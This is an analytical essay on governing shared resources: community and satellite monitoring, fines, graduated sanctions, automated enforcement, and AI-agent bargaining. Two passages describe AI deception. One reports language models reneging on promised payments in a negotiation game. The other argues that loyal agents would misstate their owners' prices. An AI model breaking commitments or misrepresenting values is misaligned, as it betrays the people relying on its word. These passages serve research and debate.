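The governments of Brazil, Peru and Colombia have already made detection much cheaper with systems that detect the loss of tree cover from satellite images and issue alerts. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) write in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* that there was no evidence that such alerts had reduced deforestation globally or in Latin America as a whole. They suggest that the alerts rarely reached the people who could respond.

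Researchers tested this explanation in 76 indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, assigning 39 of them to a monitoring programme by public lottery. Each of the 39 chose three monitors, who learned to use a smartphone mapping application. The monitors received monthly satellite alerts and were paid to go on patrol and investigate them. They had no power to punish anyone. According to World Resources Institute's *Global Forest Watch Helps Indigenous Peoples Reduce Deforestation*, the monitors presented their findings to community assemblies, which decided what to do.

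In the first year, communities in the programme lost an average of 8.4 hectares less tree cover than they would have without it, a 52 per cent reduction compared with the control group. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 19.4 hectares less to 2.6 hectares more. In the second year the estimated reduction was 3.3 hectares, and the interval again included zero. A government campaign against coca growing that year may have narrowed the difference by reducing clearing in the most threatened control communities. The first-year gains were concentrated in the most threatened half of the communities, where the estimated reduction was 22 hectares.

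Under the programme, residents became less willing to pay for community patrols and relied less on assemblies and patrols for information about the forest. The proportion who named the monitors as the authority responsible for the forest was 22.5 percentage points higher than in the control group. Slough and colleagues had expected better information to encourage collective action instead. They call this change in how people governed the forest "bureaucratization". Three paid monitors had taken over a task that everybody was supposed to share but many had left to others.

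Cheap detection replaced one local institution, the unpaid citizen patrol, with monitors chosen by the community. This is still consistent with principle 4, and the monitoring relied on the assembly for a response. Attendance at assemblies did not fall. Many of the people clearing the forest were outsiders who had made private deals with a community member or family, and a satellite image of a clearing does not show who agreed to it.

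The Peruvian trial can't show how much of the effect came from the alerts, because the communities received alerts, training and payments together. The monitoring also wasn't cheap overall, because somebody had to pay for the smartphones and the monitors even though the alerts were free.

It was one of six coordinated trials of community monitoring, which together covered 747 communities. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, by Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, analyses all six. The researchers wanted to know whether monitoring would work when an outside organisation introduced it, since communities that set up their own monitoring may differ from others in ways that also help them succeed.

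| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

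On average, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased users' satisfaction and knowledge. The reduction in use was statistically significant when data from all six countries were combined, but not in Peru alone. In Costa Rica, for example, WUR, a Dutch university that employs one of the researchers, reports modest reductions in groundwater pumping after a year.

Purohit's research brief, which shares the paper's title, reports results by country. In five countries, at least 80 per cent of participating communities monitored in every quarter. In Brazil far fewer did, and the number fell over time. The organisations running the trial had a weaker presence there, and some communities could not use the sensors meant to make monitoring easier. The effect on people's sense of responsibility for the resource was inconsistent, with an increase in Liberia and a decrease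 in Peru.

Uganda offers an unusually direct test of principle 4. In *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021) studied 110 villages that already met most of Ostrom's principles at least partly, with clear boundaries, graduated sanctions and ways of settling disputes. The villages lacked monitors who belonged to the village or answered to it. Outsiders did most of the patrolling, and residents volunteered to monitor in only 8 per cent of the villages. In the programme, six paid residents of each village measured forest use along set paths every month, put the results on a poster and presented them at a village meeting.

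The programme did not reduce overall use of the forest. In the areas that the monitors covered, 0.2 per cent of the forest was lost, compared with 0.4 per cent in the control villages, although this result is tentative. The difference amounts to about 450 square metres of forest saved per village. But the villages and their neighbours lost an estimated 12,600 square metres more in nearby forest that the monitors visited rarely or never. Two villages with extreme losses nearby account for much of that figure, but Eisenbarth and colleagues still found a net increase in forest loss when they left those villages out.

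The researchers suspect some people moved their cutting elsewhere because they feared punishment. Villagers' views on whether breaking the rules was acceptable had hardly changed, and neither had the official rules. Penalties seemed more likely to villagers who attended meetings than to those who stayed away, though people who already took the rules seriously may have been more likely to attend. If fear was the reason, the monitors deterred people without producing the conditional cooperation Ostrom describes. In the review by Cox and colleagues, communities with accountable monitors nearly always succeeded, but researchers had not introduced those monitors a few months earlier.

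A satellite covering the whole region could detect cutting anywhere, which is an advantage over six people on fixed paths. But the neighbours themselves may have done some of the extra cutting, which was worse where they had no institutions of their own for managing the forest. An image of a cleared hillside would not help much in those places unless somebody had the authority to act on it.

### Satellites with an outside enforcer

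In other cases governments have used cheap detection without local monitors. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to detect vessels in satellite radar images, and found that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems. In *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, Raynor and colleagues (2025) used similar methods to study reserves in which governments ban industrial fishing. They found about a ninth as many fishing vessels per square kilometre there as in unprotected waters. This suggests that fleets largely obey the bans, but not that satellites are the reason, since governments may have put many of the strictest reserves where few boats fished anyway.

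Brazil offers better evidence of cause and effect. Its environmental police, Ibama, used to rely on its own intelligence, hotline tips and helicopter flights that endangered its officers. In 2004 the government introduced DETER, a system that searches satellite images for new clearings in the Amazon and sends Ibama their locations in near real time. Within a decade, the rate of clearing had fallen by nearly 85 per cent. DETER was only one of several policies that could explain the fall. Comparing places with many and few officers would also be misleading, because Ibama sends more officers to places where people are clearing more forest.

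*DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses cloud cover to solve this problem. DETER can't detect clearings through cloud, so Ibama issues fewer fines in municipalities that are cloudy in a given year. After adjusting for weather, which might affect deforestation directly, the paper uses this variation to estimate the effect of enforcement between 2006 and 2016. It finds that a 50 per cent increase in monitoring and enforcement reduced deforestation by about 25 per cent. An earlier version, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, also reports that displacement of clearing into neighbouring areas does not explain the result. That differs from what happened in Uganda, possibly because DETER covers the whole Brazilian Amazon.

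This is the best evidence that an outside enforcer with cheap detection can protect a resource without help from the people who live there. The enforcement may also have reduced violence among them. *DETERring more than Deforestation* (Araujo, Possebom and Setti, 2025) applies the same method to violent deaths and estimates that DETER-based enforcement prevented 1,477 homicides a year, a reduction of 15 per cent. Its main measure also includes suicides and deaths of undetermined intent, because officials in the region often misclassify killings, but the paper reports that the finding holds under other definitions. Many of these places had contested land rights and weak institutions of all kinds. Without Ibama, they would often have had armed conflict over land rather than the kind of village association that Ostrom studied.

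However, the estimates measure the effect of officers who received alerts, not of alerts alone. Speed mattered because Brazilian law allows officers to impose more effective penalties when they catch offenders in the act, so an alert is much less useful if nobody can get to the clearing quickly. According to *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement*, the first phase of the plan that created DETER also brought more money, staff and training for the enforcement agencies. During that phase, the average annual number of notices for illegal clearing was 36 per cent higher than before, and the average fine was three times as large.

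In 2019 Brazil's government proposed halving the budget for environmental monitoring and enforcement. Climate Policy Initiative's *Brazil Knows What To Do To Fight Deforestation* (2019) estimated that the cut would probably increase Amazon deforestation by 45 per cent. Some of the money paid for monitoring, so the forecast does not isolate the value of having officers on the ground. But Ibama, the federal environmental agency, could not have stopped any clearing with satellite images alone.

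## Sanctions and disputes when every breach is seen

Suppose a machine could do the work of both Brazil's satellites and its enforcement officers, so that a penalty followed every breach and cost nothing to impose. Someone would still have to set the penalty and decide whether it should rise for repeat offenders, as it does under principle 5. Someone would also have to settle disputes, which principle 6 leaves to local arenas.

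### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of punishment in 1968. In his model, a person considering an offence compares what he would gain with the fine multiplied by his chance of having to pay it. A village can therefore get the same deterrence from many patrols and small fines as from few patrols and large fines. Patrols take people's time, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. If detection takes a lot of time, the village can save much of it by catching few offenders and fining them heavily.

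Suppose an extra cow on the meadow costs the other herders 10 a day in lost grass. For her owner to take that loss into account, his expected fine has to be 10 a day. Suppose also that patrols cost the village 1 for every percentage point they add to the chance of catching him.

| Chance of detection | Fine that gives an average of 10 | Cost of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 |
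| 50% | 20 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

The village saves 99 by choosing the first row over the last. If sensors detect every cow for free, that saving disappears and the heavy fine has only drawbacks. A herder who owns only 300 can't pay 1,000, so with a 1 per cent chance of detection he expects to lose just 3, which does not deter him. A herder who can barely pay may be ruined over 10 units of grass.

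A village that installs the sensors but keeps its old fines would make things worse. Any herder who broke the rule would be certain to pay 1,000 for damage of 10. If a lame cow can't walk down the mountain, another day on the meadow might be worth 50 to her owner. He could compensate everybody for the grass and still be 40 better off, but the old fine would stop him.

A fine equal to the harm works like a price, since it stops only breaches that gain the offender less than they harm everyone else. To stop every breach, users need a fine larger than anyone's gain. In Ostrom's herder game, overgrazing earns a herder 1 and takes 11 from his neighbour, so with flawless detection a fine of 11 would match the harm and be more than enough to stop all overgrazing.

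Free detection therefore supports half of principle 5. A fine that matches the harm rises with the seriousness of the offence but not with repetition, because a cow that strays for the third time eats no more grass than she did the first time.

Some communities charged small fines long before anyone had perfect sensors. Ostrom uses the historian Thomas Glick's work on the fine books of Castellón, a Spanish irrigation system, which list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 1,000 irrigators each had roughly 25 chances a year to steal water, and the books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8 per cent of the opportunities. The rules authorised high fines, but officials charged a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the offender could afford.

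Ostrom allows that the true rate of theft may have been up to four times the recorded rate. If the guards missed three thefts out of four, the fine under Becker's model would be four times the harm, but the actual fine was a few pennies, probably less than the stolen water was worth in a dry year. The humiliation of getting caught presumably provided much of the deterrence. Two thirds of the people fined in a year were one-time offenders, which suggests that the small fines were enough, although some of them might not have offended again anyway.

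*Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) directly compared the effects of certainty and severity in an experiment on about 89,000 households in Fresno, California, where the city allows lawn watering on only three nights a week in summer. Some households stayed under the old system, in which part-time inspectors caught about 0.4 per cent of violations. For the rest, smart meters detected every hour of heavy water use at a forbidden time. The researchers also varied the fines. The standard schedule charged nothing for the first month with a violation, $50 for the second and $100 for the third, and some households faced half or a quarter of those amounts.

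The meters reduced violations by 17 per cent, while lower fines did not change how often people broke the rules. One would expect this if the certainty of a fine can replace its severity. A violation in the second month carried an average fine of 20 cents under the inspectors, compared with $12.50 under the meters even on the lowest fine schedule. But the experiment lasted only three months and the city charged fines in just two, so households may have given little thought to the amounts.

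### Reasons to go easy on a first offence

A cow may cross a boundary because her owner drove her over it or because a storm broke the fence. Suppose that in each week of a 20-week season, a careful herder's cow has a 5 per cent chance of straying, while a cheat sends his cow across every week. A village that fines the first stray will fine 64 per cent of its careful herders. If it waits for the fourth stray, it will fine fewer than 2 per cent of them and still fine the cheat in his fourth week. In 1979, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that in a long relationship, an authority that spares people with reasonable records can deter deliberate offences without punishing honest accidents.

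A sensor that tracks only the cow can't show why it crossed, so this reason for leniency remains. It would disappear if a machine could also detect the cause, because the village could then excuse a crossing caused by a storm and fine a cheat in his first week. Users would still have to agree on how much care to expect from one another, such as how often a herder should check his fence, and whether a careful herder should still pay for the grass his cow eats.

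Designers of computer systems face the same difficulty even when they can log every action. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes graduated sanctions for AI agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge, with a procedure for telling a malfunctioning agent from a hostile one. Many agents don't remember earlier penalties, so they would learn nothing from a warning, and the system has to restrict what they can do. Johnson's simulation did not test the sanctions.

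Users also differ in what they gain from a breach and in how they respond to a penalty. The theoretical biologists Yoh Iwasa and Joung-Hun Lee argued in 2013 that graduated punishment is efficient when people differ. A village that doesn't know which members will heed a warning can warn every offender first and reserve heavy fines for those who ignore it. An enforcer that knew each user well enough could choose the right penalty the first time. But two herders might then pay different fines for the same breach because one is more stubborn, and users might prefer a common scale that treats them alike, even if it works slightly less well.

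With better information, an enforcer could tell a farmer whose crop is dying from one who is pretending, but somebody would still have to decide whether a dying crop excuses taking water out of turn. Ostrom suggests that users might excuse a neighbour they catch in trouble because they know they may be in the same position one day and will want some understanding themselves. Leniency is then a form of mutual insurance, in which each farmer tolerates small losses in his neighbours' bad years in return for the same treatment in his own. Farmers would still have bad years if enforcement were free, so this insurance would still be useful.

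The goodwill of people who usually comply matters less if an enforcer can compel obedience for free, at least where the rule is precise. But a commons also depends on effort that is hard to specify. In the Japanese villages that McKean studied, households had to help with the annual burning of the commons and fight the fire if it jumped the firebreak. A sensor could confirm that a villager turned up, but he might still work less hard if he resented how the village had treated him.

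### Would full enforcement have helped Yamanaka and Shiwa?

Users responded very differently to hardship in two of McKean's cases. Yamanaka's inspectors ignored illegal cutting during the depression, while the men of Shiwa guarded their dikes every night of the drought. They made no allowance for hardship, though a farmer with dying crops may have had as good an excuse as a Yamanaka family without fuel or income.

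The main difference was how much harm one offence could do. Yamanaka could withstand losing some trees for a few years, while in Shiwa a single broken dike could deprive other farmers of water they badly needed. Becker's model fits both responses fairly well. The wood was probably worth more to a desperate family than the tree was to the village, so a fine equal to the harm would not have stopped the cutting. In Shiwa, such a fine would have been enormous.

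But the model assumes that offenders can pay. Full enforcement in Yamanaka would have meant confiscating the wood or putting families into debt, to protect a commons that survived without it. It is hard to see how that would have served the users. In Shiwa, full enforcement clearly did serve the users, since they gave up their nights to achieve it.

Yamanaka might have done better still by fully enforcing a different rule. The village could have allowed each family a few large trees until the depression ended, and used a sensor to check that nobody took more. Families would not have had to sneak out at night, and timid families would have got as much wood as bold ones. But the villagers may have limited their cutting partly because they still thought it was wrong. With an official allowance, every family might have taken its full share, desperate or not.

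### What counts as a day's work

Ostrom explains the need for principle 6 with a seemingly simple rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day to help clean the canal before the rainy season. An irrigator might send a child of nine or a man of 75. The worker might go home after four hours, or spend the whole day on the stretch beside the irrigator's own farm. A camera could record all this without settling whether the irrigator had followed the rule. That question matters because if some households get away with sending weak workers, the others will stop sending strong ones.

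Some rules require judgement every time anyone applies them. In Valencia, a farmer may take all the water he needs on his turn, as long as he doesn't waste any. A meter can measure how much he takes, but the farmers have to decide how much of it is waste. A fixed quantity would be easier to check, but it wouldn't account for what each farmer had planted.

Valencia's irrigators take their disputes to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that has met weekly for centuries. There are no lawyers. The presiding officer questions the people involved, and the members decide the case immediately, without the member whose own canal is at issue. Much of the court's work is establishing what happened, which sensors could do instead. The court would still have to decide cases in which everyone accepts the facts but disagrees about the rule.

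There could be many such cases, to judge by an experiment that Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented in 2013. They asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (Ars Technica, 2013) reported that the programmers were third-year students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks to do it. They all received the same data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and the speed limits on the route. One group had instructions to follow the letter of the law. Others worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

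In an experiment on automated speeding enforcement, programs given the same hour-long drive issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues write in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in that hour, on a route with at most two police cars on any given day.

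The programmers had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses, because hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set at it. They also had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds. Continuous detection raised this second question, which a police officer taking a single reading with a speed gun doesn't face. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that nobody wanted to drive on roads policed by their own program, except one programmer who would have written in an exemption for herself.

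If fines equalled the harm done, it would matter less how breaches were counted. A herder who pays for the grass his cow has eaten owes the same amount whether the cow crossed the boundary once or twelve times. But the users would have to agree on what the grass was worth, and when a speeding driver hits nobody, people can disagree even about what the harm is.

The programmers had no legal training, which may explain some of the spread. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether legal expertise helps. Fifteen teams were asked to write software that tells people how part of the US bankruptcy code applies to them. Six of the teams paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even these teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. The teams were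 small and inexperienced. A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer mistakes, but it would still face questions that the rule's writers had never answered.

Current AI research addresses such gaps directly. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two methods from American law: giving a model principles for interpreting rules, and repeatedly rewriting the rules to make them less ambiguous. Both showed some promise for making the model's judgements more consistent. But a machine could consistently count four hours as a day's work when most of the irrigators think it should be six. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that applying principles always involves discretion, and that leaving that discretion to machines is "an enormous delegation of power".

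If a machine could settle any dispute instantly and for free, a local court would no longer save users time or money. They might still want to keep it because its members decide what the rules mean. Even if irrigators themselves wrote a rule requiring a day's work, an outside enforcer that decided what counts as a day's work would in effect be making part of the rule.

### Whether every breach should have consequences

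Legal scholars have argued about perfect enforcement for about two decades. Jonathan Zittrain warned in *The Future of the Internet* (2008) that devices under their makers' remote control would allow laws to be enforced almost completely, including bad laws and mistaken court orders. Michael Rich's article *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* examines a device that stops a car from starting if the driver has drunk too much. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main objections in this literature: disobedience can be productive, emergencies call for human judgement, and social and economic life depends on some routine rule-breaking.

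Hartzog and colleagues add that legislators wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and officers would be lenient. They propose that governments that automate one stage of law enforcement should preserve inefficiency in another. If cameras detect every speeding car, for example, people should decide which drivers to penalise. They could then spare a driver who was rushing someone to hospital, which the law may excuse on grounds of necessity.

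This argument is a convincing defence of human judgement but a weaker defence of inefficiency. An overworked police force lets people off because it is busy, so a driver rushing to hospital is no more likely to escape punishment than one who is showing off. Officers may also be more lenient towards some groups than others, and Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that automation can reduce such bias. If a law is tolerable only because the police rarely enforce it, legislators could change the law.

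A village can also write leniency into the rule itself by setting a tolerance, leaving the first offence unpunished and listing acceptable excuses. McKean's villages excused households from collective work for illness, a family tragedy or a lack of able-bodied adults to spare. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues point out that the law already has ways to excuse, justify or forgive minor violations. If every breach were seen, a village could apply its list of excuses to everybody, including people with no friend among the inspectors.

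Fresno's scheme was quite lenient. Besides the free first month, the city penalised each household at most once a month and offered help with setting sprinkler timers. Even so, the number of households calling the water department rose by 654 per cent, and complaints and disputes rose by 1,102 per cent. Smaller fines did not reduce the complaints. The city suspended the fines, weakened the rules and finally adopted new ones that in effect outlawed automated enforcement.

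One explanation is that the rule had survived only because the city rarely enforced it. In the summer of 2016, 68 per cent of households broke it at least once. Van Doren's review of the study, *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be called "optimal hypocrisy", since the law satisfies activists while most people carry on as before. Another possible reason is that the meters could not distinguish a lawn sprinkler from a shower. The city had to treat any use above 300 gallons an hour (500 or 700 for some households) as outdoor watering, so it perfectly detected something slightly different from what the rule prohibited. The complaints don't prove that the scheme was bad for Fresno as a whole, because heavy water users and wealthier households complained more than others.

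Written exceptions cover only situations that somebody has foreseen. A former detective in Hirano, another of McKean's villages, once found thirty people, including some heads of leading households, cutting poles on a commons that was still closed. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the village headman had set the opening day so late that they might lose the crop. They still had to pay a fine, but they made a donation to the village school instead of giving the usual sake.

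Perfect detection would have changed little in this case, because the detective caught them anyway and the penalty was mild. If a machine had kept them out, as Rich's device keeps a drunk driver off the road, they might have lost their vegetables because of the headman's mistake. A ruinous automatic fine could have had the same effect. Productive disobedience can therefore continue even when every breach is detected, if people can still break the rule and bear the penalty. Such disobedience would also matter less in a village that could change the opening day as soon as somebody objected.

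A rule can leave unforeseen cases to somebody's judgement, for example by excusing anyone whom the village assembly finds to have had good reason. The village then needs an assembly to hear the case, so principle 6 is needed again. The alternative is to let the enforcer judge what counts as a good reason. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents' enforcement abilities to both strengthen and undermine the rule of law, and warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle. If one system judged excuses for every village, a mistake about what counts as hardship would affect all of them at once.

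Major League Baseball has found a way to combine accurate detection with human judgement. An umpire has to decide whether each pitch the batter doesn't swing at passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate defined by the rulebook. Wang and colleagues describe how the league spent seven years working out how to automate these calls with cameras. The system it tested in the major league in 2025 enforced a zone different from the rulebook's. Umpires still made every call, but a team could appeal to the machine, whose decision was final. A team that lost two appeals in a game could not appeal again in that game.

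In a 2024 survey by the league, 54 per cent of players and coaches preferred this arrangement, 38 per cent wanted umpires alone and 8 per cent wanted the machine to make every call. Among fans the figures were 47, 30 and 23 per cent. People may want different things from a game than from an irrigation system, where a family can lose its crop because of a wrong call. But a village could use sensors similarly, leaving everyday enforcement to its guards and consulting the recordings only when a farmer disputes a fine.

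## Bargaining: would users with free contracts need the principles?

A village or an outside enforcer imposes fines on people. In Coase's world, users can instead pay one another for restraint. With a free and binding contract, Ostrom's two herders would agree to hold back. If AI agents could arrange such contracts among any number of people, a village might need no grazing rules, only a list of rights and a way to trade them.

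### A personal agent for every herder

Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that learns its owner's preferences and bargains with millions of other agents. If a family's child has asthma, for example, its agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, then pays or takes the detour. On a meadow, a herder's agent could offer the neighbours money for the grass that an extra cow would eat, and the price would rise as the meadow dried out.

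Krier reads both Ostrom and Coase as showing that people can settle conflicts without a central planner, but that transaction costs often stop them. This fits what Ostrom writes about the cost of changing rules. But Törbel's centuries-old grazing rule was not the kind of deal Krier has in mind, because it bound villagers who had never negotiated it or been paid to accept it.

Deals that need many people's consent are harder to arrange. A developer who needs every homeowner in a street to agree may meet one who demands an absurd price. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment he would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with a common price. Krier thinks homeowners would do best to answer honestly, since overstating their minimum could prevent the deal and wouldn't raise their own payment.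 That seems too optimistic for a small group, because if the common price has to satisfy the most reluctant homeowner, that homeowner can raise it by exaggerating.

Krier proposes two further guards against holdouts. People who keep naming very high prices pay a fee, set as a percentage of the price they name, and any group that vetoes a project must compensate everyone who loses by the veto. Suppose the fee is 5 per cent a year. A herder who demands 1,000 for a right worth 50 to him then pays 50 a year. But a herder who really values the right at 1,000, perhaps because his family has always used that corner of the meadow, pays the same fee. A holdout would also have no reason to join a scheme that charges holdouts, so somebody needs the authority to make him pay.

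Krier accepts that governments would still have several tasks. Courts would enforce a contract when a company refused to pay, and the state would define property rights and ban catastrophic risks that no payment could cover. He would also settle some community questions by giving everyone an equal vote, regardless of wealth.

*The Coasean Singularity?* is more cautious about the gains. It expects agents to lower costs, but also to make prices less transparent and cause congestion. If offers cost nothing to send, for instance, a herder's agent may have to sort through thousands. The chapter treats the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

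### What AI agents do with binding contracts

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested the favourable case, in which two agents can make a contract that enforces itself. Language models played a game on a small board of red and blue squares. A player must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so they may need each other's chips to cross. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one who fails earns nothing.

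Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. On 20 boards neither player needed help, on 20 both did, and on 40 only the blue player did. Without contracts, the players could promise to pay for each other's moves and then break the promise. On average they failed to make 32 per cent of the payments that came due, ranging from 1 per cent for Haiku to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model.

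In another version, the players negotiated before they moved, and a separate model turned their agreement into code that made the payments automatically. These contracts raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where the players needed each other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games, up from 61 per cent without contracts.

Players did worse with contracts in ordinary language than with no contracts, and both players finished in only 46 per cent of these games. The contracts covered about as many squares as the coded contracts did. Players who had one usually still needed additional trades, but they proposed fewer of them and often refused a trade on the grounds that the contract already covered them.

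The gains from coded contracts were also uneven. On boards where only the blue player needed help, the blue player scored 68 per cent more with a contract than without one. The red player could have demanded a lot in return for helping, but did not gain significantly.

Guaranteed enforcement clearly helped, as Krier would expect. Stronger models would presumably close much of the remaining gap, since these ones mostly failed to spot good deals. But the game was an easy test of free bargaining. The players had no secret values, and because there were only two of them, neither could stay out of the talks and benefit from a deal that others had made. Economists have shown that bargaining can fail without these advantages, even when it costs nothing.

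### When each side hides what a right is worth

Suppose one herder holds the right to graze a cow and another wants to buy that right. Each knows what the right is worth to himself, but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The right should change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever both sides would benefit, if both traders are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them. The theorem covers every procedure, however fast or cheap. It requires only that the traders' ranges of possible values overlap and that each trader's value could fall anywhere in his range. If everyone knew that the seller's value was below 40 and the buyer's above 60, a fixed price of 50 would always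 work.

Both traders have a reason to misstate their values. A seller who would accept 40 asks for more, in case the buyer is willing to pay it. An outsider could remove this incentive by charging the buyer whatever value the seller states and paying the seller whatever value the buyer states. Neither could then improve his own price by lying. But if the values are 40 and 60, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 60, and the outsider loses 20, the entire gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would work in this example.

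Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure transfers the right only when the buyer values it by at least 25 more than the seller. To see what this costs, put the values on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the buyer's value minus the seller's d. Small gaps are more common than large ones, and for positive gaps the probability density of d is 1 − d. The average gain is then:

- if every worthwhile trade happens, the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6
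- under the best procedure, the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64

The herders therefore get about 84 per cent of the possible gain. They miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones.

A simple game reaches this limit. Each trader writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller who values the item at 40 asks for 51.7 and a buyer who values it at 60 offers 48.3, so they don't trade. If the buyer values it at 70, he offers 55 and they trade at 53.3.

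If the other herder holds the right at the start, he keeps it, because he values it at 60 and the man who values it at 40 has no reason to buy. When herders don't know each other's values, who holds the right at the start can therefore affect who ends up using it, which the simple version of Coase's argument rules out. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, show that under certain assumptions about preferences, the most efficient procedure is always biased towards the status quo. On a meadow, this would mean too many cows if herders start with the right to graze as they please, and too few if their neighbours start with the right to stop them.

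A superintelligence that knew everyone's valuations would remove this failure, because it could compare the two values and name a price between them. Krier's agents might not, because he wants them to keep their owners' information private and to act as loyal advocates. A loyal agent would misstate its owner's price to get a better deal, just as the herder would, only faster. To prevent this, the herders would have to let a single machine see both their values and trust it not to favour either side. Medema notes that economists' schemes for drawing out such information involve some centralisation, which fits poorly with a theorem about people making their own deals.

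### When people gain by staying out of the talks

A loss of 16 per cent may be tolerable when two people trade one right, but larger groups can do much worse, even if nobody has private information. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that economists had overlooked what it means for an agreement to be voluntary. In their model, people first decide whether to join the talks, and then only those who joined bargain, with the full efficiency that the Coase theorem describes.

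Suppose six households share a canal. A new weir would be worth 10 to each of them and would cost 25, so the village would gain 35. Everyone knows these figures. The households that come to the talks build the weir if it is worth it to them, and split the cost equally. Two households would not build, since they would pay 25 for benefits of 20, but three would. The water then reaches all six households, including any that stayed away from the talks.

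| Households at the talks | Gain to each household there | Gain to each household that stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 6 | 5.83 | – |

If all six households plan to come, any one of them would do better to stay home, where it gets 10 instead of 5.83. Staying home is also better when five or four plan to come. With exactly three, each has a reason to come because the weir depends on all three. The village then gets its weir, but only half the households pay for it. If nobody plans to come, no household has a reason to come alone, and the village gets nothing.

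Every household would like to be one of the three that stay at home. If they can't agree on who goes and each decides at random, one equilibrium is for each to attend with a probability of about one in five. At least three households then attend only 9 per cent of the time. Dixit and Olson likewise find outcomes ranging from fully efficient to extremely inefficient in their own model.

Households that attend could refuse to build until everyone comes. With five present, waiting for the sixth would cut each household's share of the cost from 5 to 4.17, so the refusal is believable if another meeting costs each household less than 0.83. But in a village of 600 households with a weir that costs 2,500, one more contributor would save each of the others less than 0.01, so even a very cheap meeting would not be worth holding and the absent household could safely stay at home. This may be why Dixit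 and Olson find that their efficient outcome disappears with even very small transaction costs. A large village could therefore be much worse off if bargaining were nearly free than if it were completely free.

The households already know everyone's valuations, so revealing them would not help. Dixit and Olson turn to a kind of coercion to restore efficiency. The village could require every household on the canal to pay its share, whether or not it came to the talks. All six would then gain 5.83. Ostrom's second principle, which ties what users contribute to what they take, can provide this requirement if the rule binds everyone. It would still be needed to stop people living off their neighbours' contributions, even if meetings were easier to hold.

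The households could also cut off water to anyone who had not paid. Medema agrees that bargaining over shared benefits requires some way to exclude people who stay out of the deal, which is a reason for clear boundaries. But exclusion does not always solve the problem. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) study goods from which owners can exclude others, with clear rights and no transaction costs. They give examples in which the only equilibrium is inefficient, because some people do better by staying out while others build, then negotiating access.

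In the village, suppose the weir costs 45, so that each of the six households would pay 7.50. Once five have built it, they gain by letting the sixth in for any fee. If the latecomer bargains the fee down to 5, he pays less than he would have as a founder. The five could threaten never to admit him, but they would lose his fee if they carried out the threat. A rule that fixed the late-entry fee in advance would protect them, provided they could not waive it later.

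These problems arise only among three or more people. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, a later version of the work, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that bargaining between two parties is efficient in all the equilibria they consider. But when more than two parties are involved and participation is voluntary, there are situations in which every such equilibrium is inefficient.

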